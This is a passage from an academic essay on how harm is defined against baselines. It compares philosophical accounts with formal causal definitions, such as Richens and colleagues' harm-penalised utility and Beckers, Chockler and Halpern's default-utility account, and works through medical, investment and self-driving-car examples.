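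They also test two repairs that still apply to individual acts. One compares the act with a situation in which the agent neither performs it nor does anything *instead* of it. In that situation, Alexander would usually still kick Brian without singing. But suppose he wants to show off his multitasking and cares only about doing two things to Brian at once. If he neither sang nor did anything instead, he wouldn't kick Brian either, so the song again counts as a harm.

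The other repair compares how the victim would have fared if the agent had done *only* the act in question with how the victim would have fared if the agent had done nothing. This works for both songs and both kicks. But suppose Alexandria injects Brianne with two chemicals that together give enormous pleasure, although either alone would have caused enormous pain. The repair implies that each injection harmed Brianne, even though she felt no pain, because she would have suffered if it had been the only one.

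These cases are stronger than the ones Johansson and Risberg used in 2023. In one of those, Batman asks Catwoman which golf clubs to buy for Robin, and she recommends an excellent set. If she had said nothing, Batman's ignorance would have led him to buy an even better one. Immerman's account implies that her advice harmed Robin. Johansson and Risberg now admit that this implication is not obviously unacceptable, since she interrupted a process that would have gone better for Robin. Alexander's song doesn't interrupt any such process.

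The counterfactual comparative account does better than Immerman's on all the simultaneous acts, but it still gives the wrong result about Phil. Perhaps a neutral baseline should differ as little as possible from what actually happened. It would remove the kick without replacing it with something worse, and leave everything else the agent does as it was. The multitasker case shows why this is hard to state as a counterfactual, because sometimes the agent wouldn't have done the rest without the act we want to remove.

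### One patient on every baseline

Suppose a patient's well-being stands at 50 when she arrives at a hospital. Without treatment, she will fall to 30. Standard care would raise her to 60. Her carer gives her a different treatment, which leaves her at 45. Suppose also that he would otherwise have used an outdated method, which would have left her at 20.

| Baseline | Her level in it | Verdict on the actual treatment |
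|---|---|---|
| Her earlier state | 50 | Harm of 5 |
| What the carer would otherwise have done | 20 | Benefit of 25 |
| What the carer owed her, if that was standard care | 60 | Harm of 15 |
| Doing nothing to her | 30 | Benefit of 15 |
| The normal course, if most carers give standard care | 60 | Harm of 15 |
| The normal course, if this carer usually uses the outdated method | 20 | Benefit of 25 |

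People can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether the treatment harmed the patient. On Zhou's account, the baseline is her earlier level of 50, but the treatment probably isn't a harm, because her illness caused the fall and the treatment only reduced it. Under Nozick's rule, the baseline would be standard care rather than the carer's usual method, because the patient would prefer standard care.

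If the baseline is what the carer owed her, the verdict depends partly on facts that have nothing to do with her body. If the hospital had run out of the standard drug and the carer gave her the best treatment left, he probably owed her no more than that. The baseline is then 45 and he has not harmed her, although she feels the same.

Each comparison is useful for a different purpose. If she wants to know whether the treatment was better than going home, the relevant number is 30. If she wants to complain about the carer, it is probably 60. The outdated method matters to someone deciding whether to persuade the carer to drop the new treatment, because the carer would go back to that method. These uses explain why each comparison can seem natural, but they don't show which one defines harm.

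### Whether every account needs a baseline

Every account of harm may seem to need a baseline, stated or not. Even a non-comparative account needs a threshold for what counts as a bad state. The patient at 45 is in a bad state if the threshold is 50, but not if it is 40. Unruh calls both the threshold and the earlier level in her hybrid account baselines, and Harman's appeal to the normal healthy state for a species also looks like a comparison.

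Causation raises a similar issue, because anyone using a non-comparative account has to decide whether the treatment caused the patient's condition. The treatment caused her to be at 45 rather than 30, but the illness, not the treatment, caused her to be at 45 rather than 50. Contrastive accounts such as Northcott's make the alternative explicit, as does Harman's phrase "rather than in a better state".

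The best reply is that a baseline is a situation with which we compare a person's actual condition, such as her past or another way things could have gone, and a fixed list of bad states is not such a situation. We can find out whether someone is in pain without considering her past or any alternative. Rabenberg notes that Shiffrin likewise defines harm without comparing different times or possible worlds. A threshold is the same for everyone, and we can apply it to a person without knowing her history or what her doctor might have done. If we call a threshold a baseline, we lose a distinction that matters when someone is born with a painful condition and has no better past or alternative life.

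The reply works well for pain but less well for discomfort, deformity and weak eyesight, which vary by degree, so someone has to decide where the bad states begin. The point about causation doesn't depend on whether the list is fixed. A defender can deny that causation always involves a contrast, and in simple cases the question doesn't seem to matter, since a man who breaks someone's nose causes her pain on any ordinary view. But if a treatment leaves a patient in less pain than before, we can't decide whether it caused the remaining pain without asking what it changed.

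Some accounts state neither a baseline nor a threshold. Johansson and Risberg ask only whether an event adversely affected someone's well-being. Folland proposes that, roughly, an event harms a person if and only if it is fitting for her to disfavour it for her own sake. Both accounts are easy to apply to a kick. But the patient at 45 could reasonably be glad of her treatment when she thinks of 30 and resent it when she thinks of 60. To settle whether it harmed her, a defender of either account would have to say whether the effect was adverse or which reaction is fitting, and it is difficult to see how to do this without choosing between 30 and 60 as the baseline.

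Not every account of harm needs a baseline, because on a non-comparative account a person can suffer harm without our comparing her with anything. But we do seem to need a reference point to judge mixed or partial effects and to measure them. Someone who wants to calculate harm can't leave that reference point to intuition, so the formal definitions that computer scientists have proposed specify a default action or a default level of utility.

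## Harm measured against a default action

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients, and doctors can choose between two treatments. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80 of every 100 patients survive. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) say in *Counterfactual harm* that doctors nevertheless favour the first, because nobody who dies on it would have lived without it.

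An algorithm that compares only survival rates can't distinguish the two treatments. Richens and colleagues wanted a measure of harm that could distinguish them and that a machine could use to choose actions. They started from the counterfactual comparative account but replaced the nearest possible world with a causal model and a default action, both of which somebody has to supply.

### Harm in a causal model

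A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes and on a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise terms, so once we fix their values, the equations determine the rest. To represent an intervention, such as giving a patient a drug regardless of what her doctor would have chosen, we set the treatment variable to a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment, we work out which noise values fit what did happen to her, keep those values, change her treatment and solve the equations again.

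In the model that Richens and colleagues give for the two treatments, the noise consists of three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust, 40% are resistant to the first treatment, and 20% are allergic to the second. The equations are then simple:

- Without treatment, a patient survives if and only if she is robust.
- On the first treatment, she survives if and only if she is robust or not resistant.
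- On the second treatment, she survives if and only if she is not allergic.

The expected harm of an action is the average, over all patients, of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action)

We take the maximum for each patient before averaging, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. Expected benefit is defined the same way, with the subtraction reversed. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies on the treatment but would have lived without it.

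Patients who die on the first treatment are resistant and not robust. They make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of all patients, and all of them would have died untreated, so the expected harm is 0. The second treatment kills the 0.2 of patients who are allergic to it. Half of these are robust and would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
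| Survive | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Die but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Live but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An action's expected utility minus the default's always equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. In the last row, both differences are 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm, in the sense that it will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with the same amount of extra benefit.

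To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty:

harm-penalised utility = utility − λ × harm

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent needs 1 + λ units of extra benefit to accept one unit of extra harm, so an agent with λ = 1 needs two. With λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7, which breaks the tie in favor of the treatment doctors prefer.

Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. The usual remedy is to penalise variance, but then the assistant never makes the $10 trade. It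 enlarges the investment if its aversion to risk is low and cancels it if its aversion is high. The penalty includes market swings that Alice would have faced anyway, as if the assistant had caused them.

If the default is leaving the investment alone, the $10 trade has no expected harm, because Alice ends up $10 better off however the market moves. A harm-averse assistant makes that trade once its harm penalty, λ, reaches about 12. At lower values the assistant still multiplies her investment by 20, so the penalty protects Alice only if someone sets it high enough.

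### Objectives without counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues prove that no factual objective avoids needless harm in every environment. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and what happened. Expected utility and rewards learned from human feedback are both factual. A designer therefore cannot always avoid causal models by adjusting the score, such as by making a death on the second treatment in the first example count for more than a death on the first.

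They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. A simplified version of the proof uses two hospitals where half of the patients would survive untreated and 80% survive with either drug A or drug B. In both hospitals, 20 of every 100 patients given drug B die, including 10 who would have lived untreated. Drug A also leaves 20 of every 100 dead, but all 20 would have lived untreated in the first hospital and none would have in the second.

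The two hospitals have identical survival statistics, so a factual objective gives drug A the same average score in both, and likewise drug B. If it ranks A higher, it recommends the more harmful drug in the first hospital, and if it ranks B higher, it does so in the second. If it ranks them equally, it permits the more harmful drug in both. Retraining the system on new data from either hospital doesn't help as long as the objective stays the same.

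The theorem assumes that the user's utility depends at least partly on outcomes. For the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each must be better than the worst outcome of the others. This rules out only unusual cases, such as a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. The theorem also assumes its definition of harm is correct. It proves that a bad environment exists, but doesn't show that a system is likely to encounter one or that the harm there would be large.

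Richens and colleagues also prove that maximising harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful in any environment when λ is above zero. But the agent has to calculate the penalty from the correct causal model. A system that had seen only the survival statistics could not tell which hospital it was in, so it could not calculate the penalty correctly. The theorem is a good argument that avoiding harm requires more causal knowledge than outcome statistics contain, but it does not show how a system would get that knowledge.

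### A dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues tried the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a published model, fitted to data from randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each daily dose. They defined utility as the improvement in symptoms and the default as a dose of zero, so the drug harmed a patient if her symptoms would have improved more without it.

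The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Halving the expected harm reduces the drug's effect by only 0.2%, and cutting the harm by 90% reduces the effect by 2%. Lowering the dose reduces harm far more than it reduces the effect because average improvement is nearly flat near its peak, while patients' responses vary more as the dose rises.

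With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. Only about 4 patients in 1,000 do worse than they would have without the drug. A 90% cut in expected harm is therefore a reduction of less than 0.005 points, which is why λ has to be so large before the dose changes much.

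The harm is small partly because the model ignores side effects that don't affect the symptom score, and partly because it gives each patient the same random fluctuation with the drug as without it, which cancels when we subtract one outcome from the other. If the fluctuation could differ between the two situations, more patients would do worse on the drug. The result shows that two doses with almost the same average effect can differ greatly in expected harm, but it isn't by itself a reason to prescribe less aripiprazole.

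### Who chooses the default

In Richens and colleagues' account, unlike in the counterfactual comparative account, the person asking the question chooses the comparison. If she makes leaving Phil alone the default, the coach harms Phil by choking him.

They give no general method for choosing a default, but they discuss several cases where they think the wording of the question implies one. The harm figures below follow from their model of the two treatments and apply to a patient who has died.

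| Case | Default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies on the first treatment | No treatment | 0 |
| Guidelines require the first treatment, but the doctor gives nothing | First treatment | 0.6 |
| The doctor follows guidelines and gives the second treatment, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction | No treatment | 0.5 |
| A bystander with no duty of care gives nothing | No treatment | 0 |

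The 0.6 is the chance that a patient who died untreated was not resistant to the first treatment, and the 0.5 is the chance that an allergic patient was robust. (Richens and colleagues deal with the golf clubs in the same way, by making it the default not to give them.)

The negligent doctor and the bystander do the same thing to the same patient, but only the doctor harms her, because the default is what the agent was obliged to do. When the doctor follows guidelines, using that default would mean comparing the treatment with itself, and any action compared with itself has zero harm. Critics have made this into an objection. Richens and colleagues instead compare the treatment with no treatment, because they think the question in this case is about the treatment's intrinsic harm.

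They consider this flexibility a strength. Whether a treatment is effective depends on what it is compared with, and medical researchers don't expect the definition of a treatment effect to choose the comparison for them. The analogy is fair, but researchers state the comparison when they report a treatment effect, whereas a rule against harm usually doesn't include one. If an AI system has to decide whether an action is harmful before taking it, there may be no question whose wording indicates which default to use. Its designer has to specify the default beforehand, drawing on the same views about duty and normal practice that philosophers disagree about.

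### Harm along one causal path

A default action is not enough to settle some cases. Suppose Bob has $2, and Eve, a skilled thief, is about to take both dollars. Alice, another thief, takes $1 first, which puts Bob on his guard and makes Eve give up. In a second case, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly.

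Richens and colleagues think that Alice harms Bob in the first story but not in the second, yet the same equations describe both. On a scale from 0 to 2, Bob's outcome is 1 after Alice acts. It would have been 0 if she hadn't acted, and 2 if neither woman had touched him. With doing nothing as the default, the ordinary calculation gives max(0, 0 − 1) = 0, so by this measure Alice harms him in neither story.

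Their solution is to measure harm along chosen causal paths. Alice's act affects Bob directly, and also indirectly by stopping Eve. To measure the direct harm, we suppose that Alice didn't act and that Eve still did nothing, as in the actual case. Bob would then have been at 2, so the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, because the purpose of shooting Bob was to change what Eve would do.

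The calculation gives the verdicts they want only after they look at Alice's reasons. They accept that whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which paths we mean, which brings them close to Norcross's contextualism. Someone who dislikes contextualism could reply that Alice harms Bob in one respect in both stories but does not harm him overall in either, and that the theft seems worse because it was wrong. Hanna's treatment of the hired killer would support this reply.

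Choosing paths doesn't help with the two gunmen. Neither man's shot is an effect of the other's, so there is no path between them to block, and each shot still counts as causing zero harm.

### What trials can tell us

In the model of the two treatments, the patients who die on the first treatment would all have died without it. No ordinary trial could establish this, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. In a trial of either treatment, 50% of patients would survive without it and 80% would survive with it.

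The figures still limit how much harm is possible. Of every 100 patients, 20 die with the treatment and 50 would die without it. The 20 might all be patients who would have lived untreated, or none of them might be, so the expected harm is between 0 and 0.2. More generally, the probability that a patient dies on the treatment and would have lived without it can't be larger than either the death rate with the treatment or the survival rate without it.

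Richens and colleagues suggest that when the causal model is unknown, an agent can use the upper bound on harm instead of its true value. This is cautious, since the true harm can't be higher. But the upper bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent following this advice would again be indifferent between them. The original example depends on knowing how the treatments work, for instance that the first has no effect on the patients it fails to cure.

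Information about patients can narrow the range. If a blood test identified the robust patients, a trial of the second treatment could report their deaths separately. It would find that 20% of them died. Since they make up half of the population and would all have lived untreated, the harm would be exactly 0.1. Real tests rarely predict so well who would have survived. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, warn that when outcomes are more varied than life and death, the range probably stays too wide to be informative even with such data.

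### Rankings that run in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud also found a problem that more data would not solve. In their invented example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, and doctors choose among three options. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from 1, the worst, to 6, the best.

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
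| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

When the default is the current treatment, a new treatment harms a patient if she does worse on it than she would on the current one, and benefits her if she does better. Doctors switch to the new treatment if it is at least as likely to benefit a patient as to harm her.

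Strong antibiotics harm a patient only if they leave her with extensively resistant tuberculosis when she would otherwise have had the latent form. Half of the patients develop the resistant form, but up to 1/6 of all patients could be people who develop it and would have died untreated, so they benefit. The probability of harm is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2 and the probability of benefit is between 1/2 and 2/3, so the doctors switch to strong antibiotics.

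Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones harm a patient only if the strong ones would have cured her and the weak ones don't. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, and up to 1/6 of all patients could be people whom either drug would cure. The probabilities are the same as before, and the doctors switch again.

Compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm a patient if she develops multidrug-resistant tuberculosis and would otherwise have had the latent form. Each condition holds for 5/6 of patients, so both hold for at least 2/3 and at most 5/6. The two switches each seemed to do more good than harm, but together they have left most patients worse off than if nobody had treated them.

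The circle arises partly because the rule counts how many patients suffer harm and ignores how severe the harm is. Saving someone from death counts the same as sparing her some nausea. The baseline also changes at each step, from no treatment to strong antibiotics. If the only outcomes are life and death, all harms are the same size and the circle can't arise.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call an interventionist definition, on which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. Because expected utilities are numbers, the rankings they produce can't form a cycle, and trials can estimate them without any claims about what would have happened to individual patients. Sawant and Stensrud point out that the three options can come out in any order, depending on the utilities chosen. Their definition also doesn't preserve the distinction that Richens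 and colleagues started with. Both of the original treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither counts as harmful, although one kills people who would have lived.

The harm-penalised objective also avoids the circle, because it accounts for the size of each harm. The default carries no penalty, so an agent with λ above zero leaves it only for an option with higher expected utility. Even if each new choice becomes the next default, expected utility rises at every step, so the agent can't return to where it began.

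But in the tuberculosis example, such an agent's choice depends on the default. If we use the ranks from 1 to 6 as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. Whichever option is the default, each of the others would leave some patients worse off than the default would, and so carries a penalty. A harm-averse agent would therefore choose the default, whether that was no treatment, weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics.

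### Treatment over many months

Most patients need more than one treatment decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy for making a series of choices. In its example, four patients each receive surgery or medication on two occasions. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery first and medication second gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

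The method compares each action with a reference action. The harm rate is the probability that a patient does worse on the chosen action than she would have on the reference action, and the harm value also accounts for how much worse she does. The system learns to maximise the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where β works much as λ does. The reference can also be a whole policy, such as a hospital's existing practice.

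Data can't show how a patient's outcomes under two treatments are related, so Li and colleagues assume a correlation between them and repeat the analysis with different values. If patients who do well on one treatment also tend to do well on the other, few will do worse on the treatment that is better on average, but more will if the outcomes are unrelated.

The method was tested on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with monthly measurements over five years and four possible drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm achieved an average outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 0.268. Policies that penalised harm reduced the rate to between 0.065 and 0.130, depending on β and the assumed correlation, but their average outcomes were lower, between 4.90 and 5.70. The treatment choices recorded in the data did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

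The reduction in harm is large, but achieving it lowers the outcome by 6% to 19%, far more than in the aripiprazole model. The harm rates are also only as meaningful as the reference action, which was one of the four drug combinations. Li and colleagues give no clinical reason for choosing it, and a different reference would have produced different rates. They report a rate of 0.268 for the policy that ignored harm at every correlation they tried, although their formula makes the rate depend on the correlation. The results may therefore understate how much the harm rates depend on the assumed correlation.

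The method also measures harm one step at a time, unlike the counterfactual comparative account. It compares this month's outcome with what it would have been on the reference action, rather than comparing how the patient's life goes as a whole. A drug that makes her ill for a month and then keeps her well for years would count as harming her in that first month. The later gains still count towards the total outcome, but they don't cancel the penalty.

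### Inferring harm from behaviour

If an AI system has its own causal model, that model implies something about how much harm the system's actions cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much of this an observer could infer from the system's behaviour. They assume that the system chooses whatever its model predicts will have the highest expected utility, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the system was observed.

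Even then, behaviour narrows the answer only to a range. Bellot and colleagues prove this for outcomes that are either good or bad, using the same kind of reasoning that applies to trial data. Correctly predicting how many patients will survive each treatment doesn't determine which of them would have survived the other treatment.

The range is sometimes narrow. If every patient survives a treatment, an accurate model can't imply that the treatment kills anyone. But suppose a medical system prescribes the second of the original treatments and correctly predicts that 80% of patients will survive with it and 50% without it. Its model might imply that all of the deaths were unavoidable, or that every patient who dies would have lived if the system had done nothing. The system's prescriptions and predicted survival rates would be the same in both cases, so an observer would have to examine the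 model to find out which it implies.

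## Harm measured against a default level of utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility rather than a default action. The default utility is a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. The paper uses structural causal models, as Richens and colleagues do, but combines them with a more permissive test of causation.

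Suppose an agent does *x*, and the outcome for some person is *o*. Her utility *u* runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and *d* is the default. The act harms her if and only if:

1. *u(o)* < *d*, so the outcome leaves her below the default, and
2. for some alternative act *x′* and some better outcome *o′*, doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′*.

We can call these the default condition and the causal condition. The act *strictly* harms her if it also meets a strictness condition, which requires that the alternative would not have been worse for her. Formally, *u(o)* ≤ *u(o″)*, where *o″* is what would in fact have happened if the agent had done *x′*.

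The causal condition resembles contrastive accounts such as Northcott's, and the default condition is the main addition. Neither is enough alone. Suppose Barney has a painful disease. Pill A by itself partly cures it, pills A and B together cure it completely, and nothing helps without pill A. He takes only pill A. If the default is full health, pill A caused an outcome below the default, but it plainly didn't harm him. The causal condition explains why, since he would have been worse off without it. (Skipping pill B did harm him, on this definition.)

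### Keeping some facts fixed

The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have been different without the act. It fails when a backup cause is waiting, as it was for Batman, whose heart attack killed him just before a cannonball would have. Beckers and colleagues use a test that Halpern adapted from his earlier work with Judea Pearl. On this test, *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′* if:

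1. *x* and *o* both happened,
2. the outcome would have been *o′* if the agent had done *x′* and some set of other facts had stayed as they actually were, and
3. *x* contains nothing superfluous, which matters only when the cause combines several events.

The set of facts can be empty, in which case we are back to the simple test.

The model of Batman's death has three equations. His heart stops if and only if he has a heart attack. The cannonball kills him if and only if it hits him and his heart has not already stopped. He dies if and only if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him. The cannonball hits him in every row of this table:

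| | Heart stops | Cannonball kills him | Batman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Dead |
| No heart attack | No | Yes | Dead |
| No heart attack, and the cannonball still doesn't kill him | No | No | Alive |

The last row holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman. Without the heart attack he then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If life is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is being alive, the heart attack harmed him. It also strictly harmed him, because with nothing held fixed he would have been dead without it too, and a tie meets the strictness condition. The cannonball did not harm him, because his heart had stopped whether or not it hit him.

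This verdict depends on how much detail the model contains. If it includes only the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, we can't separate being hit by the cannonball from dying of it, and the heart attack no longer passes the test by itself. The two gunmen remain a problem even in a detailed model. If one of them doesn't fire, the other's bullet still kills the man, and holding actual facts fixed doesn't prevent this. The two shots pass the test only as a pair, so the definition implies that they harm the man together and that neither harms him alone, as Feit also holds.

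### Custom and the default

Batman kept the golf clubs and so caused Robin to go without them, which meets the causal condition. Whether he harmed Robin depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues think nothing in the usual story entitles Robin to expect clubs, so Robin is not below the default and Batman didn't harm him. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him a set at the start of every season. The default could then be that Robin gets his clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them.

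They make the same point with an example about tipping. Batman thinks about tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the natural default is receiving a tip, so Batman harms the waiter. He doesn't harm the waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip. The equations and utilities can be identical in the two countries, so only the default explains the difference.

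Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, and they welcome the resulting disagreements. They suggest that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending his life may have different defaults in mind. But custom can't be the only guide, because then the slave owner in Nozick's example would not harm a man by beating him less severely than usual.

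### The car and the fence

Bob is in the driver's seat of a self-driving car when it detects a stationary car ahead and is on course to hit it within 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that Bob would need 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. His utility is 0.5, and the default is 1. His utility would have been 0 if the car had hit the stationary car and 1 if he had escaped unhurt.

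Suppose the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car. But the test allows us to hold fixed the fact that it didn't hit that car. Had the car done nothing and still not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt. So steering into the fence caused his utility to be 0.5 rather than 1, and therefore harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because his utility would actually have been 0 if the car had done nothing. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

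Bob replies that the car should have alerted him. He says he would have swerved around the stationary car and returned to his lane. If he is right, the model needs a third option:

| Alternative to the fence | Bob's level if the car still hadn't hit the stationary car | Bob's level in fact | Verdict on hitting the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1 | 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alerting Bob | 1 | 1 | Strict harm |

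Bob and the manufacturer can agree about the default, the utilities and everything that happened, and still disagree about strict harm because they list different options. The manufacturer could therefore influence the verdict by building a car with fewer options, unless whoever applies the definition also counts what the car could have been designed to do.

The choice of intermediate variables can matter just as much. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. They say the rescue doesn't harm Betty if the only alternative is leaving her in the water, but their model has no separate variable for drowning. If we add one, as they did for the collision with the stationary car, we can hold fixed the fact that Betty didn't drown. She would then have been safe and uninjured without the rescue, so the rescue harms her, though not strictly,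 provided the default is being uninjured. The two cases seem alike except in how detailed their models are.

### Objections to each definition

Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action, because the default action itself could then never count as harmful. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero, yet the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. A default utility avoids this result, because it doesn't have to be the utility of any particular action.

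Richens and colleagues would again compare the drug with no treatment. This answers the objection, but only if somebody notices that the obvious default is the wrong one. They add that the rival definition relies on the more questionable assumption that nobody at or above the default utility has suffered harm.

Three of their counterexamples concern what this definition counts as harm. In the first, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. He would have died either way. But if we keep fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved him. The officer's decision therefore caused the death. It also harmed the soldier if the default is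 being alive, and that must be the default for the fatal shot to count as a harm.

The strictness condition doesn't help, because the soldier's death is equally bad for him in both cases. The causal test would also be hard to adjust, because the equations for this case have much the same structure as those for Batman's heart attack. In each case, one event leads to a death and stops a backup cause from producing it. A defender could accept that the officer harmed the soldier, but this is hard to believe when no rescue could have succeeded.

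The next counterexample needs only the simple test of causation. Alice could give Bob her golf clubs but keeps them. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob him, or that Eve wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default must be higher than Bob's level of utility after it. But Alice's decision also caused him to be at that level rather than a higher one, so she would count as harming him too. With a low default, Batman did no harm by keeping his clubs, but a low default here would mean that Eve did no harm either. A default action avoids this problem because we can compare Alice's decision and Eve's with different alternatives.

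In the last of these cases, Bob has $1. Alice steals $50 through his credit card, and a sympathetic colleague gives him $50. If the default is the $1 he started with, Bob does not end up below it, so the theft does not count as harming him. To count the whole $50 as harm, we would need a default of at least $51, and a larger theft would need a higher one. Beckers and colleagues could probably answer this objection by measuring Bob's utility just after the theft, since their models can include variables for different times.

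Richens and colleagues get $50 by measuring harm only along the direct path from the theft to Bob's money. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to produce the desired result. Their own test removes that choice by accepting any set of actual facts that reveals a dependence. This has a drawback in the officer's case, where one such set is enough to make him a cause of the death.

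### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts. For each better outcome *o′* that satisfies the causal test, they calculate:

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u(o′)*) − *u(o)*)

The harm of the act is the largest of these values. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so the default is 0.2. If she has only $5 and gives all of it, she does no harm, because she could not have given more. If she has $5 and gives $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30 and gives $5, the harm is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, because utility above the default does not count toward harm.

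Applied to the two treatments that Richens and colleagues began with, the definitions give different numbers. Here the default action is no treatment, and the default utility is that of survival:

| Option | Harm with a default action | Harm with a default utility |
|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 0 | 0.16 |
| Second treatment | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 |

Of every 100 patients given the first treatment, 20 die, and 16 of those would have survived with the second. The second treatment kills 20 of every 100, and all 20 count as harmed, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Without treatment, 50 die, and 46 of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

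Beckers and colleagues think it is unacceptable to assign zero harm to no treatment, because this implies that a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues object to assigning a harm of 0.16 to the first treatment. It never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment, and it counts as harmful only because we compare it with the best option for each patient. They say that doctors would normally call such a treatment less effective, not harmful. The 0.16 would also fall to 0 if the second treatment became unavailable, even though the first treatment's effects on patients would not change.

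Since each option gets a single number, these rankings can't run in a circle like the one Sawant and Stensrud found for tuberculosis treatments. But minimising the numbers can still lead to bad choices. Beckers and colleagues leave out the strictness condition when they measure harm because they think it rarely matters, but it does matter for Bob's car. Suppose the car can only hit the fence or do nothing. Hitting the fence causes a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing would leave Bob at 0, and the best outcome the alternative could have caused is the fence injury, at 0.5, so doing nothing also causes a harm of 0.5. Minimising harm would therefore not favour the fence. If the fence injury left Bob at 0.4, the harms would be 0.6 for hitting the fence and 0.4 for doing nothing, and minimising harm would lead to the worse crash. Restoring the strictness condition solves the problem by reducing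 the harm of hitting the fence to zero.

The choice of default can also affect which treatment is less harmful. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would probably restore her to 1 but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, medication certainly harms her, and surgery has the lower expected harm. If the default is 0.5 because she has grown used to the medication, staying on it does no harm, so minimising harm means avoiding surgery however small the risk.

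Beckers and colleagues doubt that we should simply add up everyone's expected harm when a policy affects many people. They suggest a penalty for policies that harm an identifiable group much more than the average person. They also allow probabilities to be weighted to match how people react to risk. In their example, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip, but most people still want a driverless car that travels at the limit. Treating such small probabilities as zero reproduces this preference, but it also ignores about 500 extra deaths in a billion trips, so it seems better as a description of people's attitudes than as a measure of harm. Beckers and colleagues say that policymakers will have to weigh how people do react to risk against how they should.

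### The difficulty of computing it

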